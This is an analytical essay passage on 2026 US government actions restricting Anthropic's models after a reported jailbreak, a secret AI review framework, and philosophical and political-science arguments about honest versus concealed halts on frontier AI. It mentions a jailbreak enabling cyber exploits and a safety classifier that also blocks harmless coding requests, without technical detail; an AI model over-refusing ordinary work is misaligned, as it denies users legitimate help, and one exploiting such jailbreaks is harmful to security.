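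No court has decided whether Commerce exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made that claim, among others, in a lawsuit filed on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Whether a power this large needs clearer authorization from Congress is a separate question.

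### Why the models came back

Mythos 5, the less protected model, returned first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that it no longer needed a licence for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks before this letter. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if Commerce cared mainly about who was using the models, since the government could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

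On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. A few weeks before the shutdown, Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public, which gave it a strong reason to settle instead of challenging the controls in court.

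Anthropic had warned that Commerce's approach, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is true for models released to the public if the rule barred any model in which someone found a jailbreak. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently build a model with perfect resistance, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also considers such a standard unattainable in practice.

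But Commerce never announced that rule or insisted on it. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company said openly that people would probably find other jailbreaks, but Commerce still let Fable return. Ordinary programmers bear part of the burden, because the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

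Other developers could learn little from the shutdown about what they must do to keep their models on the market. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. Those models stayed on sale. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but Spencer Fane's lawyers report that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If the tests were sound, Commerce either had evidence it did not share or applied a standard to only one company.

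### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos returned to its approved users, OpenAI held back its own new model, though Commerce had sent it no letter. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told officials who was participating. OpenAI agreed to the request, but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

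The general release followed 13 days later, on July 9. Axios had reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead. OpenAI's announcement mentioned no order or licence requirement, so the company seems to have had nothing to challenge in court.

OpenAI might have agreed to the delay anyway, since it described the model as a large step up in capability and cited uncertainty about misuse as one reason for a phased release. But it had also just seen its main competitor lose two models overnight. It is hard to call the pathway in the June 2 order simply voluntary, because Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow it.

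### The unpublished review framework

The executive order set an August 1 deadline for the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not say what it contained. The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only participating companies would learn the details.

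The order requires classified benchmarks but does not require a secret framework. Hiding the tests makes sense because a published list of dangerous cyber tasks could help attackers. That reason is much weaker for the rules on which companies should submit a model, when, and who decides.

What is known about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it excludes open models and covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining those capabilities or risks. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that by September even companies in the process were essentially relying on memory.

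| Document | Date | How the public learned of its contents |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | June 2 | Federal Register, June 5 |
| Directive to Anthropic | June 12 | Anthropic's statement the same day; Bloomberg published the letter on June 16 |
| Partial release of Mythos 5 | June 26 | Semafor's report the same day |
| Withdrawal of the controls | June 30 | Anthropic's announcement the same day |
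| Review framework | Complete by August 1, according to the White House | Accounts from unnamed sources |

The White House had still not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge, separate from the framework, on independent audits and internal controls. Duball describes the pledge as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

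### Licensing without a law, or an emergency measure?

Some critics argue that these events amount to a licensing system that Congress never created. The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), arguing that the administration now decides which standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. A president could secretly use that power to give one political party early access before an election, or to delay a competitor of a favoured company.

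The term "licensing" is somewhat too strong. A developer can still legally release a new model without asking anyone, whereas a real licensing law would make that a crime. The framework also doesn't cover developers of open models. But a company with a powerful closed model now has good reason to ask first. For such a company, the practical difference from licensing is that it cannot read the conditions or appeal a refusal.

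The administration says it faced an urgent security threat. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and he described the export control as a reluctant last resort. If he was right, waiting months for a public rule would have left the weapon available to hostile governments, and explaining the problem in detail could have taught more people the technique. After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

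The strength of this defence depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and there is little public evidence of that. Kessler pointed to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that assesses such risks. Anthropic says researchers from that centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the emergency looks doubtful, but the public knows the centre's view only from Anthropic. Urgency also justifies secrecy only briefly. Within days, Commerce could have published its legal reasoning and its conditions for lifting the controls without describing the jailbreak.

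Some observers suspected that security was a pretext. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. In August a federal judge ruled that the blacklisting violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The ruling makes retaliation more plausible but does not prove it, because a different department sent the export letter under a different law. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were also worried about cyber capabilities in general, although Anthropic had received a threat of prosecution rather than a request.

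Anthropic did not object in principle to government power over releases. Earlier in June, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment showed unacceptable risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes his proposal to limit this power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those dangers, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The directive arguably met some of these conditions, since it concerned cyberattacks and seems to have begun with a report from outside the government.

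Anthropic objected to the procedure. It wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and after the controls ended it called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. The Center for American Progress likewise wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Kessler expected more rules on frontier releases but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

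## Philosophical arguments on honesty and publicity

Anthropic's demand for a transparent process rests on the idea that a government owes people the reasons for its policies. Many philosophers agree and have proposed several versions of a publicity condition, under which a government should be able to publicize a policy and the reasons for it without causing the policy to fail or lose its claim to be accepted. Others think secrecy is sometimes right. The dispute bears on the choice between an open pause and a safety standard no one can meet, because only the standard can hide a decision to halt AI.

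Suppose a senator wants to stop frontier AI but can find only 40 votes for a pause, so the senator writes a licensing bill that requires developers to rule out misalignment with confidence. The senator knows that no developer can do this but tells colleagues that careful companies will get their licences, and the bill passes. Most people would call this dishonest, but explaining exactly what makes it wrong is harder, especially if the senator is right about the danger.

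### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known version of the condition in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", in the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). A maxim is the principle a person acts on. One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small one because it divides the large state's territory. If the large state announced that principle, its small neighbours would unite against it, so it would need to hide the principle, which Kant takes as a sign that the principle is wrong.

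The senator's maxim is roughly "I will propose a standard that no company can meet, and let my colleagues believe that companies can meet it, because my colleagues would reject a ban." If the senator read this aloud on the Senate floor, the bill would be defeated, so the maxim fails the publicity test.

But the result of Kant's test depends on how broadly we state the maxim. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would catch nobody, yet the raid is not unjust. They could safely announce the broader principle that they keep raid dates secret. The philosopher David Luban noted in *The Publicity Principle* (1996) that a maxim tends to pass more easily when it is stated more broadly. The senator could restate the maxim as "legislators should use lawful means to prevent catastrophes", and hardly anyone would object.

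Luban also discusses a case much like the senator's, in which the courts' real goal is peace but people would accept verdicts more readily if they thought the goal was justice. Announcing that policy would defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a broader policy could survive being announced, one that lets officials pursue one legitimate goal while people believe they are pursuing another. That seems too generous. If the public knew that officials followed this principle, people would doubt every goal officials stated, and someone would ask the senator whether the licensing bill was really a ban.

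It is also unclear why a policy that cannot survive exposure must be unjust. Luban answers that this failure counts against a policy only if the people who would block it have at least partly justifiable grounds. In a real Congress, some of the senator's colleagues would vote no because their voters never agreed to a ban. Their opposition is legitimate, and deceiving them is a serious wrong. Others would vote no only because AI companies fund their campaigns, and it is much less clear that the senator owes them the truth.

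Kant acknowledged that passing his publicity test does little to show that a policy is just, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. A large majority could likewise be open about its reasons for banning AI, whether they were good or terrible.

### Policies that must be public

Kant's test is hypothetical, since a policy must be able to survive publicity but the government need not publish it. The imagined audience is also an ideal, rational public, which makes the test easier to abuse. A senator who is certain that AI will kill everyone will assume that a fully informed and rational public would approve of disguising a halt as a safety standard. Any other official with a strong conviction will make the same assumption about their own deception.

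Luban's practical remedy is to make it likely that policies will actually be made public, so that officials write policies that can withstand public scrutiny. Zinkin (2016) goes further, reading Kant as imposing a moral duty not to keep our maxims secret at all.

In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson also require officials to actually state their reasons in public, and those reasons must be ones that citizens could accept. They allow some secrets, provided that citizens can debate what kinds of thing the government may hide. A classified test of a model's hacking skills can meet that condition, because people can discuss whether to keep such tests secret without seeing one. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) describes how agencies can improve decisions and deter abuse by publishing their reasons for a rule, because the people it affects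 can then assess it.

This duty does not cover every conversation. James Madison thought secrecy at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 left delegates free to change their minds, because none had taken a public position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a study of central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, who found that publicity made expert advisers less willing to dissent. A committee could therefore draft an AI safety threshold in private, as long as it then published the threshold, the analysis behind it and the effect it expected.

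Pozen (2010) points out in *Deep Secrecy* that secrets also differ in how many people know they exist. The public knows the White House has an unpublished framework for testing models, so journalists and members of Congress can keep asking for it. The senator's secret is deeper, because the public doesn't know there is anything to ask about. A developer can appeal a refusal, and a journalist can request the agency's files, but neither will find a decision to halt AI, because nobody officially made one.

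### Rawls on public reasons and public rules

One of the American political philosopher John Rawls's two separate ideas of publicity is the doctrine of public reason, which holds that people may justify political power only with reasons that free and equal citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. Preventing mass death is plainly such a reason, but a religious belief that machines should not think is not.

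Critics reply that the doctrine encourages insincerity, since people who cannot use their real reasons may offer ones they don't believe. A senator who objects to thinking machines on religious grounds might talk about cyberattacks instead. In later work, Rawls asked officials to sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer are sufficient. But the imagined senator who sincerely fears a catastrophe has a good public reason for a halt and is still deceiving colleagues about what the bill does.

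The doctrine of public rules is more useful for comparing the two routes. Rules are public in this sense if they would still work when everyone knew them and knew that others knew them. They must also be definite enough to follow, depend on information that people can get, and let others check roughly how well people comply. Rawls had principles of justice in mind, so the doctrine applies to AI licensing only by analogy. A ban on training runs above 10^25 operations fits these conditions well because a developer can count the operations in advance. A requirement to rule out misalignment is hard to follow or check, because neither the developer nor the regulator knows what evidence would be enough.

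G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who criticised Rawls, thought that a principle of justice need not specify exactly what it requires of each person. In Britain during the Second World War, everyone was supposed to "do his bit", though nobody could have stated exactly how much sacrifice that meant. One reply is that precision matters more when complying takes more sacrifice relative to the benefits. People who give up a great deal need to know how much the rule requires and whether others are making the same sacrifice.

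For AI, this reply can support either side. Stopping would be extremely expensive for developers, but the benefit would be enormous if it prevented a catastrophe, so people who are confident of the danger may accept a vague standard that sceptics would reject. Even so, a halting standard is a strange way to ask for good-faith effort, because a company that does its best gets the same refusal as one that does nothing.

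### Does a halting standard command the impossible?

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to make laws and fails in eight ways. Rex makes no general rules, keeps his rules secret, applies them retroactively, makes them unintelligible, makes them contradictory, demands the impossible, changes the rules constantly, and announces one rule while enforcing another. Fuller thought that a total failure in any of these ways produces no law at all, because law is meant to guide people by rules, and people cannot follow rules that are secret or impossible. Kant relied on a similar idea in *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, which cites the old maxim that nobody is obliged to do more than they can.

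Any developer can obey a halting standard, even though it looks at first like an impossible law, because the legal duty is not to train without a licence, and a developer can fulfil that duty by not training. Similarly, a law that lets only qualified surgeons operate does not command anyone to become a surgeon. The standard withholds permission from everyone, as an open pause does.

A rule about models already in use can demand the impossible. Suppose a law fines developers for any jailbreak in a model they have released. They can still comply by withdrawing the model, although that may ruin the business. But if they have published the weights, they cannot withdraw the model and so cannot comply. Fuller observed that officials who enforce such a law must either punish people unjustly or ignore violations, which weakens respect for the law.

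A halting standard is closer to Rex's habit of announcing one rule and enforcing another. If an agency would refuse every application regardless of the evidence, it publishes the rule "show that the system is safe and you may train" but enforces the rule "nobody may train". A developer that believes the published rule could waste months and millions of dollars on an application. But if the agency would license any developer that met the standard, it is applying the published rule, even if nobody qualifies for ten years.

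In *Secret Government* (2021), Brian Kogelmann proposes that a state should hold people accountable for breaking a law only if they knew that it regulated their conduct. A halting standard does not wrong developers by that test, because they know they need a licence. But the senator has still misled the other legislators and the voters.

### The defence of secrecy

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly. Utilitarians judge acts by how much happiness they produce. A rule such as honesty does a lot of good as long as people trust it, and a known exception weakens that trust, while a hidden one may not. Sidgwick added that it would be best to keep this opinion fairly secret as well.

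In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick's argument and apply it to a surgeon who could kill one patient undetected and use the organs to save four others. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, they accept that the killing would be right if the surgeon could expect perfect secrecy, though nobody should recommend it. Someone who accepts that is unlikely to object to misleading the Senate to prevent human extinction.

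The senator's plan can still fail on utilitarian grounds. Suppose that a halt is worth *B*, that concealment raises the chance of enacting it from 10% to 40%, and that the secret has an 80% chance of coming out, which would do damage *L*. Concealment has the better expected result only if 0.3*B* is greater than 0.8*L*, so the damage must be less than three-eighths of the value of the halt. Exposure could end the halt and discredit honest safety laws for years. If those laws were humanity's best protection, *L* could be as large as *B*, even if *B* is the survival of humanity.

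Secrecy is also much harder for a senator than for a surgeon. The surgeon acts alone and finishes in an afternoon, while a halt has to last for years. Drafters, staff and some agency officials would probably know the standard's real purpose. If 50 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it in any year, the secret has about a 60% chance of lasting one year and an 8% chance of lasting five. Even if nobody talks, anyone can notice that the agency has never granted a licence.

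Known examples of noble lies are not encouraging. In the 2023 interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer could not immediately name one that had worked, and he brought up the invasion of Iraq as one that had gone very badly. Walker, the interviewer, gave the example of official advice early in the pandemic that masks were ineffective, which officials may have given to save supplies for medical staff. Walker also noted that successful lies tend to stay hidden, so the known cases may make lying look less effective than it is.

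Singer also describes a much milder kind of secrecy. Campaigners might ask the public to give 10% of their income to the poor, because a stricter demand would raise less money, but admit to anyone who asks that giving more would be better. Similarly, an official could talk mostly about the protection a safety standard offers but admit, when asked, that no company can meet it yet. That official would be leaving something out, whereas the senator lied by telling colleagues that careful companies would qualify.

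Publicly defending secrecy also gives people a reason to doubt the defender's sincerity. After reading the 2010 paper, Caplan concluded that Singer was almost certainly pretending, for the greater good, to hold moderate views on charity. That may be unfair, but Singer cannot easily disprove it. If people who worry about AI openly defended covert halts, companies could likewise claim that any safety standard was a halt in disguise, even one they could meet.

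The two sides are closer than the surgeon example suggests. Brad Hooker, who believes that moral rules must be suitable for public acceptance, notes in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that de Lazari-Radek and Singer see strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. Their exception depends on secrecy, which a national licensing system could hardly maintain.

### Williams on rule by an elite

Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), raised an objection that would apply even if the secret were never exposed. He considered a government that makes decisions on utilitarian grounds while most of the public thinks differently. Either the government ignores what people ask for and needs some other way to stay in power, or it has influenced them so that they never ask. Williams called this "inherently manipulative" and expected it to require coercion or severe political restriction.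 It reminded him of colonial administrators, and the label "Government House utilitarianism" comes from the residences of colonial governors.

Singer replies that secrecy does not require the contempt colonial rulers had for the people they ruled, since a person can break a rule in private without feeling superior to anyone. In *Government House Moral Theory* (2021), Kogelmann tried to use Williams's work to justify a complete ban on false rationales from public officials, and found that none of the arguments succeeded.

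So Williams has not shown that officials must never hide their reasons. But the objection is stronger against a concealed halt than against a single lie, because officials would have to sustain the deception. Each year the agency would refuse further applications, and senators who knew the truth would mislead more constituents. Voters would choose between candidates without knowing which of them had decided to halt frontier AI development.

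Luban also doubts that the people in charge know better than the public. Even if only a few people are wise, it doesn't follow that the few who lead are among them. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe, so a senator's private certainty is a weak basis for overriding everyone else.

### Four kinds of halt

A halt can be intended or unintended, and officials can be open about it or not. The table applies three of the tests to the four cases that matter most.

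| Kind of halt | Could the policy survive publicity? (Kant) | Do officials give their real reasons? (Gutmann and Thompson) | Do officials apply the rule they announced? (Fuller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended and concealed | No, if we describe it narrowly | No | No, if they would refuse any evidence |
| Intended and announced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere standard, halting effect announced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
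| Sincere standard, effect unforeseen | Yes | Yes, until they notice the effect and stay silent | Yes |

Sidgwick's argument is the only defence of the concealed halt, and it depends on the plan staying secret, which it probably won't. One mitigating factor is what the political theorist Jon Elster calls "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". People who argue in public for a principle look opportunistic if they abandon it later. After promoting the bill as a safety measure, the senator would find it awkward to oppose a licence for a company that proved its model safe. The officials who run the licensing system might not know about the plan, and might apply the standard sincerely.

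Sponsors who announce that they want a halt pass all three tests, whether they write a pause or a halting standard. A pause is usually better because it spares companies the cost of hopeless applications. Sponsors might still prefer a standard if they want the halt to end as soon as someone produces good evidence.

A sincere standard also passes if officials announce its effect. They would have to admit that no developer can meet it yet and that nobody knows when one will. They should also describe the evidence they would accept. Miotti was open in this way about affirmative safety.

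If officials did not foresee that the standard would halt development, they did not lie about it. Publicity tests are little help in this case because they apply to officials' reasons, and officials had no reason for a halt they did not expect. But the public still had no chance to debate the halt. Once refusals accumulate, officials have to tell the public what is happening, or they are concealing it. After METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, a legislator who requires developers to rule out misalignment with confidence can hardly claim to be surprised when they all fail.

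### Is "prove it safe first" more honest than a pause?

Supporters of affirmative safety have a good reply to the charge of dishonesty. If they object to frontier AI because nobody can show that it is safe, "prove it safe first" is their real condition. A pause until January 1, 2029, would reflect their position less accurately, because nothing about that date makes training safe. Legislators who choose it may falsely suggest to the public that they expect to solve the problem by then.

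This reply works only if the condition is genuine. If the supporters really want to protect jobs or to keep power away from a few companies, proof of safety would not change their minds, so the stated condition is false.

A safety condition can mislead the public even if the government would honor it. When a government announces that companies may train AI models once they prove that the models are safe, most people will assume that a competent company can prove this. An offer of free meals to customers over 150 years old would fool nobody, because everyone knows that such people don't exist, whereas few voters know that the AI safety standard is just as impossible to meet.

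If no developer can meet a safety standard, Congress could say so in the statute with one sentence, such as "Congress finds that no developer can currently meet this standard." A "prove it safe first" law with that finding would be at least as honest as a dated pause and would better describe the reason for the halt. It would also effectively be an open pause, since Congress would have voted for a halt and stated how it ends. Sponsors who refused to add the sentence would have to explain why, unless they believed some developer could already meet the standard.

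### Honest but illegitimate, and legitimate but dishonest

A government decision is legitimate here if the government has the authority to make it and does so through a procedure that citizens have reason to accept. Being honest about a decision doesn't give an official the authority to make it. If a commerce secretary announced on television, "I am stopping all frontier AI because I think it is too dangerous", the announcement would be honest, but the halt would still be illegitimate if Congress had never given the secretary that power.

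Both chambers passed the senator's bill, the president signed it, and voters can replace Congress at the next election. The statute is valid, although some members voted for it because of the senator's lie. Courts sometimes reject an agency's reasons as a pretext, but that may not help here, because the senator lied to Congress and the agency may honestly believe every reason it gives for a refusal.

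## Why legislatures leave hard choices to agencies

Legislators who only want to avoid blame for a halt can pass a law that openly leaves the decision to an agency. This is easier than disguising a ban as a licensing bill, which required the senator to deceive colleagues. Political scientists have argued for decades that avoiding blame is one reason Congress delegates so much. If they are right, a vague safety standard could win votes from members who would never support a pause and have no secret plan to stop AI.

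### Shifting the blame

In *Legislative Choice of Regulatory Forms*, Fiorina (1982) asked why Congress so often creates a regulatory agency instead of writing a law for the courts to enforce. One possible reason was that legislators want to avoid the political damage of regulating directly. Congress passes a broad mandate that hardly anyone opposes, such as making workplaces safe. The agency then writes the rule that costs a factory owner money, and the owner blames the agency. Fiorina says legislators "avoid or at least disguise their responsibility" in this way (quoted in Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012, *Shifting the Blame*).

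A legislator who delegates a decision gives up some of the credit as well as some of the blame. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, describe a version of the theory by Peter Aranson, Ernest Gellhorn and Glen Robinson that includes both. Suppose a direct vote would bring a legislator credit *C* and blame *B*, and delegation moves a share *c* of the credit and a share *b* of the blame to the agency. The legislator gains by delegating when *bB* is greater than *cC*. The theory therefore predicts that legislators will vote openly for popular measures and leave unpopular ones to an agency.

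Blame probably matters more to legislators than credit. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, attributes this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. An engineer who loses a job when training stops will remember it at the next election, but nobody can point to the accident that the halt prevented. Weaver lists several ways politicians try to avoid blame. Party leaders can keep a pause off the agenda to avoid a vote, or Congress can leave the decision to an agency. Politicians can also find a scapegoat, or support a position once it becomes popular.

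In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood sorted methods of avoiding blame into three types. Presentational strategies change how people see a decision, for example by describing a halt as a series of safety findings. Agency strategies change who is formally responsible for it, for example by creating a licensing office. Policy strategies change how the decision is made so that anyone involved has less to answer for, for example by making officials apply a fixed test. A halting standard can combine all three. Congress can say the licensing office made the decision, the office can say it only applied the test, and voters may never find anyone who admits to having chosen a halt.

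### A legislator's arithmetic

Suppose a legislator expects to lose 6 percentage points at the next election by voting for an open pause. The legislator would lose 30 points if a serious AI accident happened after Congress had done nothing, and puts the chance of an accident before the election at 10%. Assume that any halt removes this risk, that the legislator cares only about votes, and that delegating the halt leaves the legislator with 30% of the blame for it.

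| Choice | Blame for the halt | Expected blame for an accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open pause | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| No action | 0 | 10% × 30 = 3 | 3 |
| Halting standard | 30% × 6 = 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The legislator does better by delegating than by passing an open pause or doing nothing. An open pause would beat inaction only if the chance of an accident were above 20%, but a halting standard beats inaction once the chance is above 6%. Between those two figures, the legislator would reject a pause but help create a standard that stops the same work. People who think AI is very dangerous may welcome this, but the same calculation would work equally well against a harmless industry that the public feared, because it depends only on what voters would blame the legislator for.

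The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the legislator kept more than half of the blame for a delegated halt, doing nothing would be the best choice. Credit can also make an open vote the better choice. If a pause won 8 points from voters who fear AI, an open vote would gain 2 points overall, while a delegated halt would gain only 0.6 points if the legislator kept 30% of both the credit and the blame. That may partly explain why Sanders and Casar, whose supporters presumably like the idea, wrote their ban and pause in plain words.

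### Experiments on who gets the blame

Bartling and Fischbacher tested blame shifting with students in Zurich. Each group of four shared 20 points worth real money. Player A could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave A and B 9 points each and the other two players 1 point each. A could also leave the choice to B. One of the two disadvantaged players could then spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

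When A chose the unfair split directly, the punishers took an average of 4.27 points from A. When A delegated and B chose the unfair split, they took an average of 1.31 points from A and 3.96 from B. A therefore received about 31% as much punishment as when A chose directly, close to the 30% in the legislator's example. The players seem to have anticipated this, since only 17% of A players delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could.

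In a version with ten rounds, the punishers kept sparing A, and delegation rose from 53% of choices in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. In another version, A could choose only the fair split or delegation, much like a senator who lacks the votes for a ban. A had to delegate to get the unfair split, yet A's punishment rose only to 1.53 points, and the increase was not statistically significant.

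In one version, A could also leave the choice to a computerised die. A lost 2.98 points when the die produced an unfair result, compared with 4.64 when A chose that result directly, so A still received about 64% of the punishment. If voters saw a safety test as a mechanical device like the die, the legislator in the example would still bear 3.8 points of blame and would do better to take no action.

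Bartling and Fischbacher found that they could predict punishment fairly well from how much each player's move had raised the chance of the unfair result. Voters might divide the blame for an AI halt in the same way. Suppose they see no chance of a halt until Congress passes a safety standard, then see a 25% chance that the agency will refuse every developer, and the agency does so. Congress has raised the chance of a halt by 25 percentage points and the agency by 75, so Congress gets a quarter of the blame. If Congress had included a finding in the statute that no developer could meet the standard, its vote would have raised the chance to nearly 100%, and it would get nearly all of the blame. Such a finding would help a halt meet the publicity condition, but it would remove much of the political reason for delegating.

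Voters may be more forgiving of delegation than games about splitting money suggest. In *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, Hill (2015) noted that people might not find an unequal split blameworthy, so punishment in these games might not measure blame. Hill instead asked participants to read short descriptions of a legislature delegating to an agency and rate how blameworthy each was. They blamed the legislature significantly less when it delegated, even if the agency had no real power to change the outcome. An agency applying a safety standard no one can meet is in much the same position, because it must refuse every applicant.

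Delegation can also change the decision itself. *Self-interest Through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber) reports three experiments in which people either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got much less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. Congress might similarly get a harsher AI halt from an agency than its members would vote for.

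Survey experiments on real programmes are closer to politics. *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance* surveyed 1,105 American adults about federal small-business loans and food inspections. A clear failure made people less willing to vote for the incumbent, but less so when they could identify an administrator who was responsible. However, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2021) found that elected executives did better after a crisis by accepting responsibility than by blaming others, because people saw them as better leaders. This should worry any president who plans to blame a licensing office, but it is less relevant to legislators, who each cast one vote among hundreds, long before anything goes wrong.

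### From the laboratory to Congress

The games show that blame can shift, but the 31% figure is not an estimate for Congress. The Zurich students played for a few dollars, and everyone knew who had made each choice. Most voters couldn't say how their representative voted on a licensing bill, which should make blame even easier to shift. However, rival candidates can run advertisements reminding voters what a legislator did, and the experiment had no equivalent.

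Some people would also understand an AI bill much better than others. Frontier developers would read it closely, see that they could not meet its standard, and know who had voted for it. They could then fund those members' opponents. A halting standard might therefore protect a legislator from ordinary voters but hardly at all from the industry. Also, no one hurt by an unfair split in the game defended it, whereas many people would thank Congress for a halt.

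### Expertise and the cost of detailed law

Epstein and O'Halloran have a less cynical explanation for delegation. They compare Congress to a company deciding whether to make a part or buy it. Writing a detailed law takes members' time, requires technical knowledge they often lack, and encourages them to trade favours. Leaving the details to an agency avoids these problems, but the agency may not do what Congress wants. Legislators who want to be re-elected delegate up to the point where the disadvantages to them of delegating more would outweigh the advantages.

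Epstein and O'Halloran tested the theory's predictions on 257 important federal laws from 1947 to 1992. They scored each law by the share of its main provisions that gave the executive discretion, reduced for constraints such as time limits, required hearings and appeals. The average score was only 18%, and 25 of the laws delegated nothing. Congress delegated more on complex subjects, as measured by the number of committee hearings. It delegated about four percentage points less when the president's party did not control both chambers.

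They also argue that Congress regularly writes its own detailed laws on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage, which it would not do if it delegated solely to avoid hard choices. This is strong evidence that avoiding blame is not the only reason Congress delegates, but weaker evidence that it plays no part, because these laws also let members hand out tax breaks and higher benefits that voters will thank them for.

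The two theories overlap more than this suggests. One of Epstein and O'Halloran's own examples is airline safety, a technical subject on which politicians get little credit when flights are safe and a lot of scrutiny when a plane crashes. They say that areas where Congress delegates heavily tend to have "only a political downside", which is very close to Weaver's argument. Fiorina also considered most of the explanations compatible and did not claim to have settled the matter.

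AI safety resembles airline safety in both respects, so either theory predicts that Congress would delegate it, but they predict different kinds of delegation. Legislators who want expertise would give the agency researchers and data, state how much risk is acceptable, and expect the agency to approve some models. Legislators who want to avoid blame would have less reason to state how much risk is acceptable, because doing so would make them responsible when the agency refused to approve a model.

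Party control also affects whether legislators delegate. Members who want a halt under a president who opposes one have reason to write it into the statute, because the president's appointees could approve everything under a vague standard. But the same members also want to avoid blame, which pushes them towards a vague standard, so they would have to choose between making a halt more likely and protecting their careers.

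An average score of 18% is also a poor guide to how much power a halting standard would give an agency. If an AI law had 40 main provisions and one let an agency decide how much risk is acceptable, the law would score at most 2.5% for discretion under Epstein and O'Halloran's method, even though that provision would determine whether anyone may train a frontier model.

### How Congress closed military bases

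Congress has sometimes delegated a painful decision without hiding that it would be painful. *Blame Games in the Political Sphere* groups military base closings with pension cuts as losses that politicians deliberately impose on their constituents. By the 1980s the United States had more bases than it needed, but each member of Congress had strong reasons to defend the local one. A 1977 law had given Congress new ways to obstruct closings, and for about a decade afterward the Pentagon closed no major bases.

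The Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act of 1990 changed the procedure for closing military bases. The defense secretary drew up a list of bases using published criteria, and an independent commission held public hearings and could change the list. The president then had to accept or reject all of it. If the president accepted, the closings went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days rejecting the entire list, since members could not remove individual bases.

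Congress never rejected a list of base closings, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting one. A member whose district lost a base could testify for it in public, vote to reject the list and tell voters about both, knowing that the base would probably close anyway. So the arrangement was partly a way to avoid blame. But everyone who voted for the 1990 act knew that bases would close, and anyone could find out who had put a particular base on the list.

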